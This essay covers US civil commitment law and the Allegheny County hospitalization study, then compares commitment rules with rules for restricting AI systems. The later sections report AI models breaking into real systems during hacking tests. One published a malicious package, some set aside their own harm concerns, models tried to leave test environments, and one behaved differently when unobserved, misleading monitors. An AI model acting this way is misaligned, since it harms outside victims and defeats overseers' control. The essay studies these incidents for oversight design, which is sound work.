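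Texas appealed, arguing that the order would force it to begin "irreversible work" and to spend money it could not recover if it won. *Bexar County defendants wait months in jail for competency treatment* (Medel, 2026) reported that Ezra refused in August to pause the order. Counties pay for the jails in the meantime, so delay shifts costs from the state to them, much as discharging patients once shifted costs from the states to the federal government. Dallas County sued the state over this cost, but in June the Texas Supreme Court declined to revive the suit (Osibamowo, 2026, *Texas isn't responsible for Dallas County's mentally ill inmate backlog, courts say*).

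### Oregon: seven days, and nowhere to go afterward

Oregon has been under a similar federal order since 2002, which limits waits to seven days. In 2025 a judge found the state in contempt and fined it $500 a day for each person who waited longer. By June 2026 it faced nearly $4.5 million in fines for almost 9,000 days of unlawful waiting. The fines did not produce enough beds, so Judge Adrienne Nelson reduced the number of people entitled to one. Her June 1 order kept out defendants facing certain lesser charges, such as mail theft and identity theft. It also allowed the hospital only one 180-day extension beyond the first year for people charged with violent felonies. A week later the state was in compliance for the first time in two years (Wilson (2026), in *Oregon State Hospital back in compliance following federal judge’s order*).

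The district attorneys of Oregon's three largest counties called the order reckless. A defendant who is unfit for trial and cannot enter the hospital may never become fit, and they said courts had released some people as a result, which one of them called "decriminalization". A lawyer for Disability Rights Oregon replied that each bed given to someone charged with a minor offense keeps a person facing a serious charge in jail longer. Both sides are right about the order's effects. It sets better priorities than Texas's waiting list, but it does not specify where a sick man who steals mail should get the treatment he still needs.

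By the end of August the average wait for admission was 2.3 days and only six people were waiting, but patients now had trouble leaving. *Dozens of Oregon Patients Ready to Leave the State Hospital* (Megaw 2026) reports the court monitor's figures for September 9, when 63 restoration patients were waiting for places in the community and had already waited 60.5 days on average. Another 26 patients had won conditional release but also had nowhere to go. The two groups filled about an eighth of the hospital's 704 active beds, roughly twice as many as ordinary civil patients did. In 2025 officials forecast that one investment program would open 689 residential treatment beds by October 2026, but they later cut the forecast to 377. Oregon could free dozens of hospital beds without building a ward if these 89 patients had somewhere else to live.

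### 1.2 million short stays

Involuntary hospitalization remains common, though long stays have become rare. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cites an estimate of 1.2 million involuntary hospitalizations a year, or 357 per 100,000 people. State and county hospitals admitted about 107 people per 100,000 in 1955, and a few of those admissions were voluntary. The comparison is rough because the modern figure includes general and private hospitals and counts a person again each time a doctor holds him. Even so, Americans are probably more likely now than in 1955 to spend a few days in a hospital against their will, and far less likely to spend years there.

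The researchers note that 1.2 million is also about the number of people in state and federal prisons. But the prison figure is the number of people held on a single day, while the hospital figure is the number of stays in a year. In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, the typical stay was 12.5 days, according to Medicaid bills. If that held nationally, the 1.2 million stays would put about 41,000 people in hospitals on an average day, about 3 percent of the number in prison.

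The national estimate is uncertain. Rates are available for only 24 of the 50 states, Pim Welle told the psychiatrist Awais Aftab in *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*. Welle, one of the researchers, is the chief data scientist in Allegheny County's human services department. Florida, where the police or a clinician can start a 72-hour hold, has more than 900 commitments a year per 100,000 people, and Allegheny County has 307. Trieste in Italy, long a model of community care, has 8. Mental illness cannot vary nearly that much from place to place, so laws, services and local habits must account for most of the difference.

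### California, New York, Oregon and North Carolina

In 2023 California's legislature broadened its definition of grave disability to include people who cannot attend to their personal safety or necessary medical care, and allowed severe addiction to count as a cause. Counties could delay the change until January 2026, and most did. New York amended its commitment law in 2025 to cover people whose mental illness leaves them unable or unwilling to meet essential needs such as food, shelter or medical care. The amendment partly confirmed what state officials had told hospitals in 2022, that such people could already be committed under existing law.

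Oregon went from one of the country's higher commitment rates to one of its lowest. Courts ordered about 1,000 commitments a year around 2000, but 79 from January through May 2024, according to Willamette Week's *The Number of Oregonians Compelled to Receive Psychiatric Treatment Is Vanishingly Small* (2024). A law that took effect in January 2026 changed the definitions of danger to self and others, widened what judges may consider, and allowed a second 14-day stay in a program that diverts people from commitment (Newell, *HB 2005 Implementation and Next Steps*, 2026).

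VanderHart (2026) reported in *Months after new law, civil commitments are up in Oregon* that Oregon courts committed 51 people in May 2026, the most in any month since at least 2022. At that pace they would commit about 610 people a year, compared with 390 in 2020. State officials warned that one month might be a blip. The same day, The Lund Report's *Oregon’s new civil commitment law is slow to spark change* (2026) described the law as not having the effects its supporters expected. Both accounts could be accurate, because courts can commit more people without the state adding beds for them. If ordinary civil patients have 6 percent of the state hospital's beds, they have about 42, fewer than the number of people committed in May alone, so most of them must go somewhere else.

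North Carolina officials have been trying to reduce commitments. A hospital there can keep someone only if two clinicians agree within 24 hours, though it can then hold the person for ten days before a judge reviews the case. A second opinion should matter most in doubtful cases. If half of all doctors would hold a particular patient, he has a 50 percent chance of being held when one doctor decides and a 25 percent chance when two must independently agree. In practice the second doctor may defer to the first, which would make the reduction smaller.

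### Executive Order 14321 and the IMD exclusion

President Trump signed Executive Order 14321 on July 24, 2025. It directs the attorney general to seek to reverse court decisions and end consent decrees that impede the commitment of people who are dangerous or who live on the street and cannot care for themselves. It also offers states help in adopting "maximally flexible" commitment standards, gives cities that enforce bans on street camping preference for federal grants, and withdraws support from "housing first" programs, which give homeless people a home without requiring treatment.

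The order has little direct power over commitment, because states write the commitment laws and run most of the public hospitals, and a president cannot appropriate money for beds. California and New York had broadened their laws before the president signed the order, and Oregon's legislature had already passed its bill. In the following year, two federal judges changed defendants' access to hospitals in Oregon and Texas through rulings in lawsuits much older than the order. Nobody can say with confidence whether the order raised the number of commitments nationally, because no national count exists that would show the change.

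Welle called the order disappointing. He said that housing subsidies work well against homelessness, while a ten-day hospital stay in his county can cost the government as much as six months' rent. The order's supporters could answer that some people are too ill to keep an apartment. Few of the people doctors already hold come from the street. In the Allegheny study, only 3 percent had used a homeless shelter in the year before, while 56 percent had been employed.

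Some bills pending in Congress would write the order into statute, and others would repeal the IMD exclusion, the 1965 rule that denies Medicaid money for most adults under 65 in psychiatric hospitals. A narrower proposal, the Michelle Alyssa Go Act, would raise the limit for exempt facilities from 16 beds to 36. It is named after a woman who died in 2022 when a man with schizophrenia pushed her in front of a New York subway train.

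Repealing the exclusion would probably do more for the supply of beds than the executive order can, because Washington would share the cost of more patients. Since 2018 states have been able to get waivers for psychiatric stays that average no more than 30 days, so the exclusion now discourages long stays most. A separate rule bars Medicaid from paying for inmates of public institutions and may exclude many forensic patients, so repeal could give states a reason to favor civil patients over forensic ones. The objections are the cost to federal taxpayers and the risk that federal money would lead states to hospitalize people who could live outside with support. *Olmstead* would limit that risk but not remove it.

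### The Allegheny County study

Whether wider powers help patients depends on what happens to the additional people doctors hold. Emanuel and colleagues produced the best American evidence on this.

In Pennsylvania, someone worried about a relative can call a county hotline. If the official who answers finds the account serious enough, the police take the relative to an emergency department, where a doctor must examine him within two hours. The doctor need not be a psychiatrist and can order a hold of up to five days. A court can then extend the hold by 20 days, and later by 90 or 180.

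Doctors try to hold the people in most danger, so comparing those they held with those they released would be misleading. The researchers instead relied on chance in how patients are assigned to doctors. An emergency doctor who finishes with one patient takes the most urgent case on the list, so within one hospital and shift, it is close to random which doctor examines whom. The study covered 16,630 first examinations of adults under 65 between June 2014 and the end of 2023, by 424 doctors at 14 hospitals. It left out repeat patients because hospitals sometimes tried to give them a doctor they already knew.

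Overall, the doctors held 78 percent of the people they examined, but the rate was 64 percent for a doctor near the lenient end and 93 percent for one near the strict end. Forty-six doctors held everyone they examined.

Suppose a lenient doctor and a strict doctor each examine 1,000 similar people. The lenient doctor hospitalizes 640 and the strict doctor hospitalizes 930. The extra 290 people are hospitalized only because of who examined them. If the strict doctor's patients later face 7.5 more violent charges than the lenient doctor's, researchers using this method attribute those charges to the 290 extra hospitalizations. Dividing 7.5 by 290 gives an effect of 2.6 percentage points.

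The researchers call such patients, whom some doctors would hold and others would not, "judgment calls" and put their share at 43 percent of everyone examined. That figure compares the strictest doctors with the most lenient, so it is closer to an upper limit than to an average. Their summary, Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), gives the main results for this group.

| Within three months of the examination | If released | If hospitalized | Increase |
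|---|---|---|---|
| Violent criminal charge | 3.3% | 5.9% | 2.6 points |
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% | 1.0 point |

Among patients whom some doctors would hold and others would release, hospitalization nearly doubled both dangers the law is meant to reduce. For every 1,000 of these patients held, about 26 more were charged with a violent crime and 10 more died than if doctors had released them.

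Lost jobs and homes may be part of the reason. People who had been working earned $6,065 on average in the three months before the examination, and hospitalization cut their earnings by $1,128 in the three months after it. Few employers hold a job for someone who is absent for a week without calling. Among people who had not used a shelter in the past year, shelter use rose by 1.5 percentage points in the following month. Hospitalization did not lead to more outpatient treatment or more filled prescriptions for antipsychotic drugs. The researchers found little sign that patients died because they had lost their drug tolerance while in the hospital.

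### Objections to the study

The writer Freddie deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, called for the paper's retraction. He has been a psychiatric patient and credits a hospital stay with saving his life. One of his objections is that the hospitalized patients were sicker to begin with, since about 48 percent of them had a serious mental illness, compared with 29 percent of those released. Welle replied that the study compares judgment-call patients who happened to get a strict doctor with similar patients who happened to get a lenient one, not all hospitalized patients with all released ones. He is right, and this objection fails if the assignment of doctors was close to random.

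DeBoer doubts that it was. A nurse might steer difficult patients to a particular doctor, or a strict doctor might work the worst nights. Comparing patients within the same shift deals with the second possibility. To test the first, the researchers checked whether strict doctors' patients differed in age, sex, race, past charges, emergency visits or the reason for the examination, and found no significant difference. Nurses could still have noticed something that isn't in the records, but they would have had to act on it consistently across many hospitals to produce effects this large.

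His objection that doctors affect patients in other ways is harder to answer. A lenient doctor might also be better at calming people, talking to families and arranging help, in which case some of the apparent benefit of release would come from seeing a good doctor. The researchers point out that different doctors treat patients on the ward, but that doesn't answer the objection for patients who went home. They also found that released patients used no more outpatient care than the others. This makes it less likely that formal services explain the benefit, but it doesn't rule out the effect of a good conversation in the emergency room.

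The method also assumes that strict doctors generally hold anyone a lenient doctor would hold. DeBoer thinks this is unlikely, because one doctor may worry most about suicide and another about violence. Welle answered that doctors who were strict with one kind of patient tended to be strict with others. DeBoer also objects that deaths and violent charges are too rare to study in one county, which is a reason to doubt the exact size of the effects more than their direction.

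A commenter on the researchers' summary noted that the effect on criminal charges overall was not statistically significant, and that there was no effect on violent charges among people the police had brought in. The researchers replied that the law is about violence, and that there were too few police cases to support a conclusion. They had also suggested that the police may arrest people the hospital turns away, which would hide any harm from hospitalization in that group. Charges are also an imperfect measure, because a patient may be charged for hitting a nurse while staff are restraining him, which could not have happened at home.

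The study cannot show what hospitalization does for people whom every doctor would hold, and hospitalization may well help them. Allegheny's doctors also hold an unusually high share of the people they examine, perhaps partly because a former patient shot nine people at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012, killing two. In a county that held half that share, the people doctors disagreed about would be sicker and might benefit more. The researchers also studied only first examinations, whereas much of the demand for wider laws concerns people with long histories of hospitalization and arrest. The results are a strong reason not to tell emergency doctors to hold more of the doubtful cases they see for the first time, but they are much less relevant to a law like Wisconsin's fifth standard, which requires a treatment history.

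### More commitment or less

Supporters of wider powers can point out that the alternative to a hospital is often a jail. Holmes spent about a year and a half in jail on three trespassing charges, without substantive treatment. A court that could have committed him early might have confined him for far less time, in a better place and without a criminal record. On this view, requiring danger before commitment does not protect a sick man's liberty, because he loses it anyway when police arrest him. His mother has asked for him to receive hospital care "for longer than three weeks", which he could not get from a five-day hold or in jail.

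The Allegheny data give little support to the idea that the results reflect stays that were too short. About 63 percent of the holds there ended within five days, which is long enough to lose a job but often too short for medication to work fully. But the researchers found similar effects on deaths and violent charges whether or not a court extended the stay, and the loss of earnings was clear only among people with longer stays. However, they did not know exactly when each patient went home, and nobody in the study had the months of treatment followed by supported housing that the better advocates of commitment have in mind.

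Opponents reply that states compel treatment because they have not paid for earlier care. In Axios' *Oregon law and Trump order aim to expand forced psychiatric care* (2025), Jude Kassar, a lawyer who represents people facing commitment in Oregon, says that the state waits for a crisis, puts people in hospitals and gives them little support afterward, so many are committed again. Kassar also fears that a lower threshold will bring in people who are less ill. These people are the most likely to resemble the judgment-call cases in Allegheny County, where a bed costs $670 a day. When Welle asked one doctor how often he felt certain of his decision after an examination, he said "rarely". A doctor in that position, like the trial judge in *Rouse*, has more to fear from a mistaken release than from a needless stay.

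Both sides describe real failures, and a state can have both at once. Over-confinement, holding people who would have been safe at liberty, now happens mostly in short stays on the judgment of an emergency doctor. Under-confinement, failing to hold people who then suffer or cause serious harm, happens mostly to people who are already well known to mental health services but for whom there is no bed. Broader criteria alone are likely to worsen over-confinement and do little about under-confinement. Holmes needed a hospital bed and a home to go to afterward, and three court orders for treatment had not provided either. Requiring a second opinion before a first hold would cost little and might spare some people whose cases are judgment calls.

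## Designing lasting rules for restricting AI systems

A court that commits a patient may misjudge whether he is dangerous, but nobody doubts that he matters morally. With some future artificial intelligence (AI) systems, people may be unsure about both. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argues that there is a realistic chance some AI systems will soon have interests that count morally for their own sake. The same systems may be able to do serious damage, so a rule that restricts them too heavily could wrong them, and one that restricts them too lightly could get people hurt.

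In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that a mandatory off-switch for AI belongs with measures such as civil commitment, quarantine and pre-trial detention, not with capital punishment. The law already governs these measures as reversible limits on liberty for the sake of public safety. Their comparison is with legal doctrine. The parallels below with the history of the state hospitals do not come from their paper or from the rest of the literature on AI welfare.

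### Safety measures as possible harms

Long, Sebo and Sims asked in a 2025 article whether AI safety and AI welfare are in tension. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes this literature as holding that, if an AI system has interests, confining, watching, modifying or shutting down the system would each be a harm, other things being equal. All four are standard tools of oversight. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) adds deception, because many safety tests mislead a system about its situation. Long, Sebo and Sims recommend looking for measures that serve both safety and welfare, and do not conclude that one must give way.

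Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe a sharper conflict through the story of Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a company builds around 2080. The company stages fake escapes to test her. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. It also makes her anxious whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it, and it deletes many copies of her. Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs, including destruction, deception, brainwashing, surveillance and confinement. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such systems until someone has solved these problems.

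Bradley and Saad reject a self-defense plea by the company because it deleted many of the copies when they were too incoherent to threaten anyone, and because it knowingly created the danger. The second reason may show that the company owes Emma something, but the neighbors did not build her, and they keep their claim to protection. Emma is also an easier case than today's language models, since most people would accept that a working copy of a human brain has interests. It is much less clear that language models do, or that "confinement" means anything for a system with no wish to be elsewhere.

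Alexander and Simon name Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, among several prominent people with the opposite worry, that AI rights would get in the way of shutting down a dangerous system. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" because he thinks models trained to believe their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* describes one way this could happen. Companies often use one AI to check another, and a checker that regards shutdown as a harm may have a motive to shield the system it is checking. Nobody has yet shown such a link in current models. Suleyman's objection also applies more to what companies teach their models than to the rules people adopt. A company could decide to store a retired model, and never delete it, without training any model to see itself as a victim. (Models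 also learn from published text, though, which includes this debate.)

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* gives safety researchers a reason to study the subject, whatever they think about consciousness. If AI systems have states that work like distress or satisfaction, those states will affect what the systems do.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) go further and defend AI rights as a way to protect people. They expect that AI systems with human-level abilities will, by default, have goals that people do not share. In their model, each side then does best by disabling the other first, although a fight would badly harm both. Rights to make contracts, hold property and sue could change that. Suppose striking first would gain either side 5, once, while trade under enforceable contracts would gain each side 1 a year. If both expect more than five years of trade, and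 each trusts the other not to attack, both gain more from peace than from striking first.

The argument depends on the AI having something to gain from people. A system that could produce nearly everything more cheaply by itself would lose little by attacking them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* also argues that a bare right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little for human safety. That seems right, but it isn't an objection to granting the right for the AI's own protection.

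Some experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) expected AI safety and AI welfare to conflict. Others thought people would make sacrifices to protect AI only if they themselves benefited. The hospitals' history supports the second view, because patients left fastest when it saved the states money.

### Four break-ins during tests

In 2026 Anthropic found that several of its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left Claude connected. The models also ran without the filters that normally block hacking, because the tests were meant to measure what they could do.

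In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for ways to get money to pay for a phone number. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for less than an hour, but 15 real systems installed it, and the model used stolen credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early on, it had written in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later dismissed this concern, partly because the date was given as 2026.

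In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 identified a company as real but attacked it anyway because it had the same name as the fictional target. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one, and stopped when it identified the victim as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon the task and could not.

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents within six weeks. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described something closer to an operational failure, in which the models believed what their instructions said. Anthropic withdrew that claim in a fuller assessment in September. It found two faults in the models themselves, a tendency to read evidence in whatever way let them continue and a willingness to do harm to finish a task. It found no attempt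 to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise.

### An overt act or a forecast

*Lessard* required a recent overt act. A similar rule for AI would let a company or regulator restrict a model only after it had done, attempted or threatened serious harm. Such a rule would not have prevented the January break-in by the early Opus 4.6, because no earlier one was known. It would have done little to prevent the later ones, because nobody noticed the break-ins when they happened. Anthropic began looking only in late July, after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models, and the two victims it could reach at first had detected nothing. Parents know when their son pulls a knife on them, but the victims of an AI break-in may not know it happened, so an overt-act rule for AI needs someone whose job is to look for such acts.

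A single act can also be misleading. In July, Anthropic took some comfort from the fact that the research model had stopped by itself. Researchers then reran the model many times from the point where it had stopped, and it stopped again only about 5.5 percent of the time. An overt-act rule would have credited the model for stopping, even though that was mostly luck.

The alternative is to restrict models that look likely to do harm. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe, so a rule based on them would not have restricted Mythos 5. After the incidents, the company built simulations of them.

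| Claude model | Took a severely harmful action in a simulated hacking exercise | Tried to leave its test environment in other tasks | Involved in one of the four real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | Yes, an early version |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | No |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | No |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | No |
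| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | No |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | No |

Mythos 5 stands out clearly in the hacking simulation. But a rule restricting every model that scored 30 percent or more would also have restricted Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and it would have cleared Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, although a version of each had attacked real systems. On the other test, Sonnet 4.6 looks worst, though it had no part in the four incidents. The comparison is rough because some of the newer models may never have run in a faulty environment, and because an automated examiner was trying to provoke bad behavior, which probably made the percentages higher than they would be in ordinary use.

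Because break-ins by AI systems are rare, trying to predict them would produce many false alarms, as it did with Steadman's predictions of violence. Six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic first reviewed had led to a break-in. A monitor that wrongly flagged just 1 percent of the harmless runs would raise about 1,410 false alarms to catch those six. That would be intolerable for a court deciding on years of confinement, but it may be reasonable for a company deciding whether to stop a test and have someone read the record. A forecast can therefore justify halting a run or cutting off internet access, but a lasting restriction should require an act, or at least repeated failures in simulations that the model had no good reason to think were fake.

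### How much proof, and of what

As in commitment cases, the proof required should depend on how bad each possible mistake would be. If a break-in is 99 times as bad as a needlessly interrupted test, a 1 percent chance of a break-in justifies interrupting the test. If permanently deleting a model that has interests would be as bad as the break-in, deletion requires a more than 50 percent chance of a break-in, and a higher chance still if a milder measure would work. For AI, a standard of proof that rises with the severity of the measure makes more sense than a single standard for every restriction, which is roughly what *Lessard* imposed.

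The kind of evidence matters as much as the amount. Commitment courts rely heavily on what patients tell psychiatrists, and Anthropic at first relied on what its models had written in their reasoning, though it later said it should have been more cautious. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but when researchers edited the record to make the internet look more real, it kept attacking at about the same rate. It stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. It also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

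The same reasoning misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions in that incident. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and gave the monitor only the actions, it flagged about 50 percent. This supports something like the overt-act rule as a rule of evidence, with the most weight on conduct. But the argument does not hold everywhere, because in the research model's case the monitor would probably have detected nothing if the model had not described the harm in its reasoning.

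Someone would also have to decide how likely it must be that a system matters morally before it gets any protection. Commitment law doesn't help here, because no court had to ask whether Alberta Lessard had interests. Bradley and Saad would extend moral consideration to any system with a non-negligible chance of being a moral patient. That threshold is sensible for precautions that take little effort, such as keeping a copy of the system, but too low for more demanding ones, since many systems might meet it.

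### Deadlines, reviewers and advocates

Companies decide for themselves when to lift their restrictions on AI, much as hospitals around 1950 decided when to release a patient. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April. During the freeze it flagged more than a tenth of the environments as faulty and brought those back only after repairs. After the July incidents it paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, riskier kinds of training. Anthropic set the conditions for resuming and itself judged whether it had met them.

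These pauses seem to have been serious, and they slowed the company down. They restricted the company's own work more than they restricted any particular model. But the company that decides on these restrictions also profits from lifting them. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and one version without them. Staff found the version without the exercises much more usable, and the company chose it, although it had done slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake.

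A fixed deadline would have to work differently for a model than for a patient. The Baxstrom patients grew older and probably calmer while the state held them, but a stored model does not change, so it will be as dangerous after a year as on the first day. Releasing it automatically would therefore be reckless. However, the safeguards around it may have improved by then, and researchers may understand it better, so the deadline should trigger a new decision, and whoever wants the restriction to continue should have to give written reasons.

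The review won't mean much unless someone outside the company conducts it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks. It has access to a wide range of records and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR has disagreed with Anthropic before, concluding in May that part of a company risk report did not adequately support its claim that a certain catastrophic risk was very low (METR, 2026).

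METR's job, however, is to find danger, and no one is assigned to argue the model's side. *Lessard* required a patient's lawyer to argue for what the patient wanted. An advocate for an AI system would struggle to do the same, because the company's training shapes what the system says it wants. Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies AI welfare, works with Anthropic to interview Claude about its preferences. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* compares these interviews to a baker asking his croissant whether it is flaky. Bradley and Saad make the related point that Emma's consent would be worth little after so much deception and adjustment.

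The advocate would probably have to act more like a guardian, but a better one than Lessard's. It could demand to see the evidence, ask whether a milder restriction would be enough, and object when a deadline passed without a decision. It could do all this without knowing the system's preferences. The advocate should be a person or an organization, because an AI might be motivated to shield other AI systems, as *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* describes.

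### Milder measures, and what happens afterward

A search for less restrictive alternatives would have found several in the Claude case. Anthropic believes that none of the break-ins would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. Its standard filters against hacking would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. A weaker safeguard, which checks each action before the model takes it, would have stopped 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the research model's. Preventing these attacks did not require deleting a model or withdrawing it from use, though some of these measures would make it impossible to measure how well a model can hack.

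One of the easiest remedies was to stop giving the models false information. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the configuration fails, the instruction still applies, whereas the false statement could lead the model to explain away evidence that it has access. Deception is also on Bradley and Saad's list of wrongs, so this change is a small example of the kind of measure that Long, Sebo and Sims were looking for. However, a tester studying how a model behaves when apparently unobserved still has to mislead it.

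A rule for AI should also provide money for what happens after a system is released from restrictions, which *Lessard* did not do for patients. A released system might return to general use, work in a closed environment under close monitoring, or stay in storage, and each option requires computers and staff. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a company that keeps them can run the model again. Storing them costs little and keeps other choices open, but the promise offers no protection if the company closes.

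If a law required hearings, an advocate and regular reviews for every restricted model, but nothing for deleting one, companies would delete models to save money. Alabama faced a similar incentive after *Wyatt*. Deletion should therefore require at least as much review as restriction. The developer should also pay for storage in advance, while it still has revenue from the model.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* proposes taxing systems that show signs of being moral patients, and taxing uses that would harm them if they are moral patients. The revenue could fund care and research. But taxing the signs gives companies a reason to train them away. A company would owe less tax on a model that had learned never to mention distress, even if nothing else about the model had changed.

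### Where the comparison with patients fails

The biggest difference is that a paused model may lose nothing it could notice, whereas a patient held needlessly for fourteen years loses that much of his life. Alexander and Simon note that digital systems always pause briefly between steps of computation, so an off-switch only makes one of those pauses longer. They conclude that American law could require an off-switch even for an AI with full rights as a person, as long as the suspension is reversible and someone reviews it. They think a permanent kill-switch would be harder to justify.

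Suspending an AI system instead of deleting it answers much of Suleyman's objection, and it means that restricting a system too much does far less harm than confining patients too much did in the hospitals. But it works only if somebody eventually decides whether to turn the system back on. A suspension that nobody reviews has the same result as deletion, and a company that has lost interest in an old model has no reason to review it.

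Copying makes AI systems harder to regulate. A court can hold a hearing for each patient, but a company may run thousands of copies of one model at once, so any hearing would have to be about the model rather than a single copy. The copies also share the same flaws. At the rate in Anthropic's first review, a million similar runs would produce about 43 break-ins. And if a developer has published a model's weights, no order can recall every copy.

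On the other hand, copies of an AI model allow experiments that nobody could perform on a patient. Researchers can put the same model in the same situation a hundred times and count what it does, which is how Anthropic discovered that the research model's restraint was mostly luck. If the copies have interests, these experiments may wrong them, and Bradley and Saad's example includes this kind of repeated testing.

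The possible scale of harm also differs. Most violent patients endanger one person or a few, so a society can survive waiting for an overt act, but it might not survive the first overt act of a much more capable AI. Alexander and Simon therefore begin with people's right to protection from catastrophe, which they think no scheme of AI rights may weaken. The scale of possible harm is the best reason to give forecasts more weight for AI than *Lessard* gave them for patients. But the same argument can justify restricting almost anything, because even a tiny probability of catastrophe can outweigh any harm to the system. Commitment standards widened in this way when nobody had to say what harm they feared. A regulator should at least have to describe how the harm would happen and which of the system's tested abilities would make it possible.

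Tests are less informative when an AI system knows it is being tested. Anthropic warns that models may recognize an evaluation and behave better during it, as a prisoner might before a parole board. In the hacking simulations, however, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved worse, taking severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. Those results may exaggerate the danger, since a person who shoots someone in a video game has threatened nobody. But Mythos 5 also stated that its surroundings were fake when it was on the real internet. The UK AI Security Institute, which had a similar incident in its own testing, reported in October 2026 that Mythos 5 attacked no less often in replays that identified the target as a real, unrelated person. A system's statement that it thought it was only being tested should therefore count for little in its defense.

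Finally, Lessard had constitutional rights before she went to court, and her lawyers argued about what those rights required. AI systems have none, and according to MINT's *AI Welfare*, some American states have already moved to ban legal personhood for them. Alexander and Simon themselves think that today's language models do not qualify as persons. For now, any protection would have to be a duty on companies, as with laws against cruelty to animals. Such duties are easier than rights to pass and to repeal. Officials would also have to enforce them, because a wronged system cannot sue.

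### Bills and company commitments in late 2026

Congress has not yet passed any of the major bills on advanced AI. *The Strongest AI Bills Yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three of them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is less strict and would set no binding federal safety standards.

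These proposals would mainly change who reviews restrictions. At present the company decides on a restriction and chooses its own reviewer. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. That is more independence than a hospital superintendent allowed anyone in 1950, but Anthropic still grants the access and could presumably end it, while a government evaluator would not need the company's permission.

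AI restrictions and mental health policy differ less in who pays. Anthropic bears the cost of its own pauses, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring. People whose systems a model damages may also bear costs. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable to outsiders for unintended harm their models cause, shifting some of that cost back to the company that can prevent the harm. In mental health policy, costs usually shifted to whichever government had not made the decision.

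An approval rule has a clear end, because the restriction lifts when the regulator approves. Anthropic's pauses end when the company is satisfied, though it has also called for the whole industry to adopt a verifiable way of pacing development, which would take some of these decisions away from it. If La Fond and Durham are even partly right that the law swings with the public mood, a bill passed soon after a disaster might be much harsher than these three.

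A model that is never approved may not be preserved. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of models it releases or uses significantly in-house, but that promise might not cover an early version that fails its tests, such as the version of Opus 4.6 that broke into outside systems in January.
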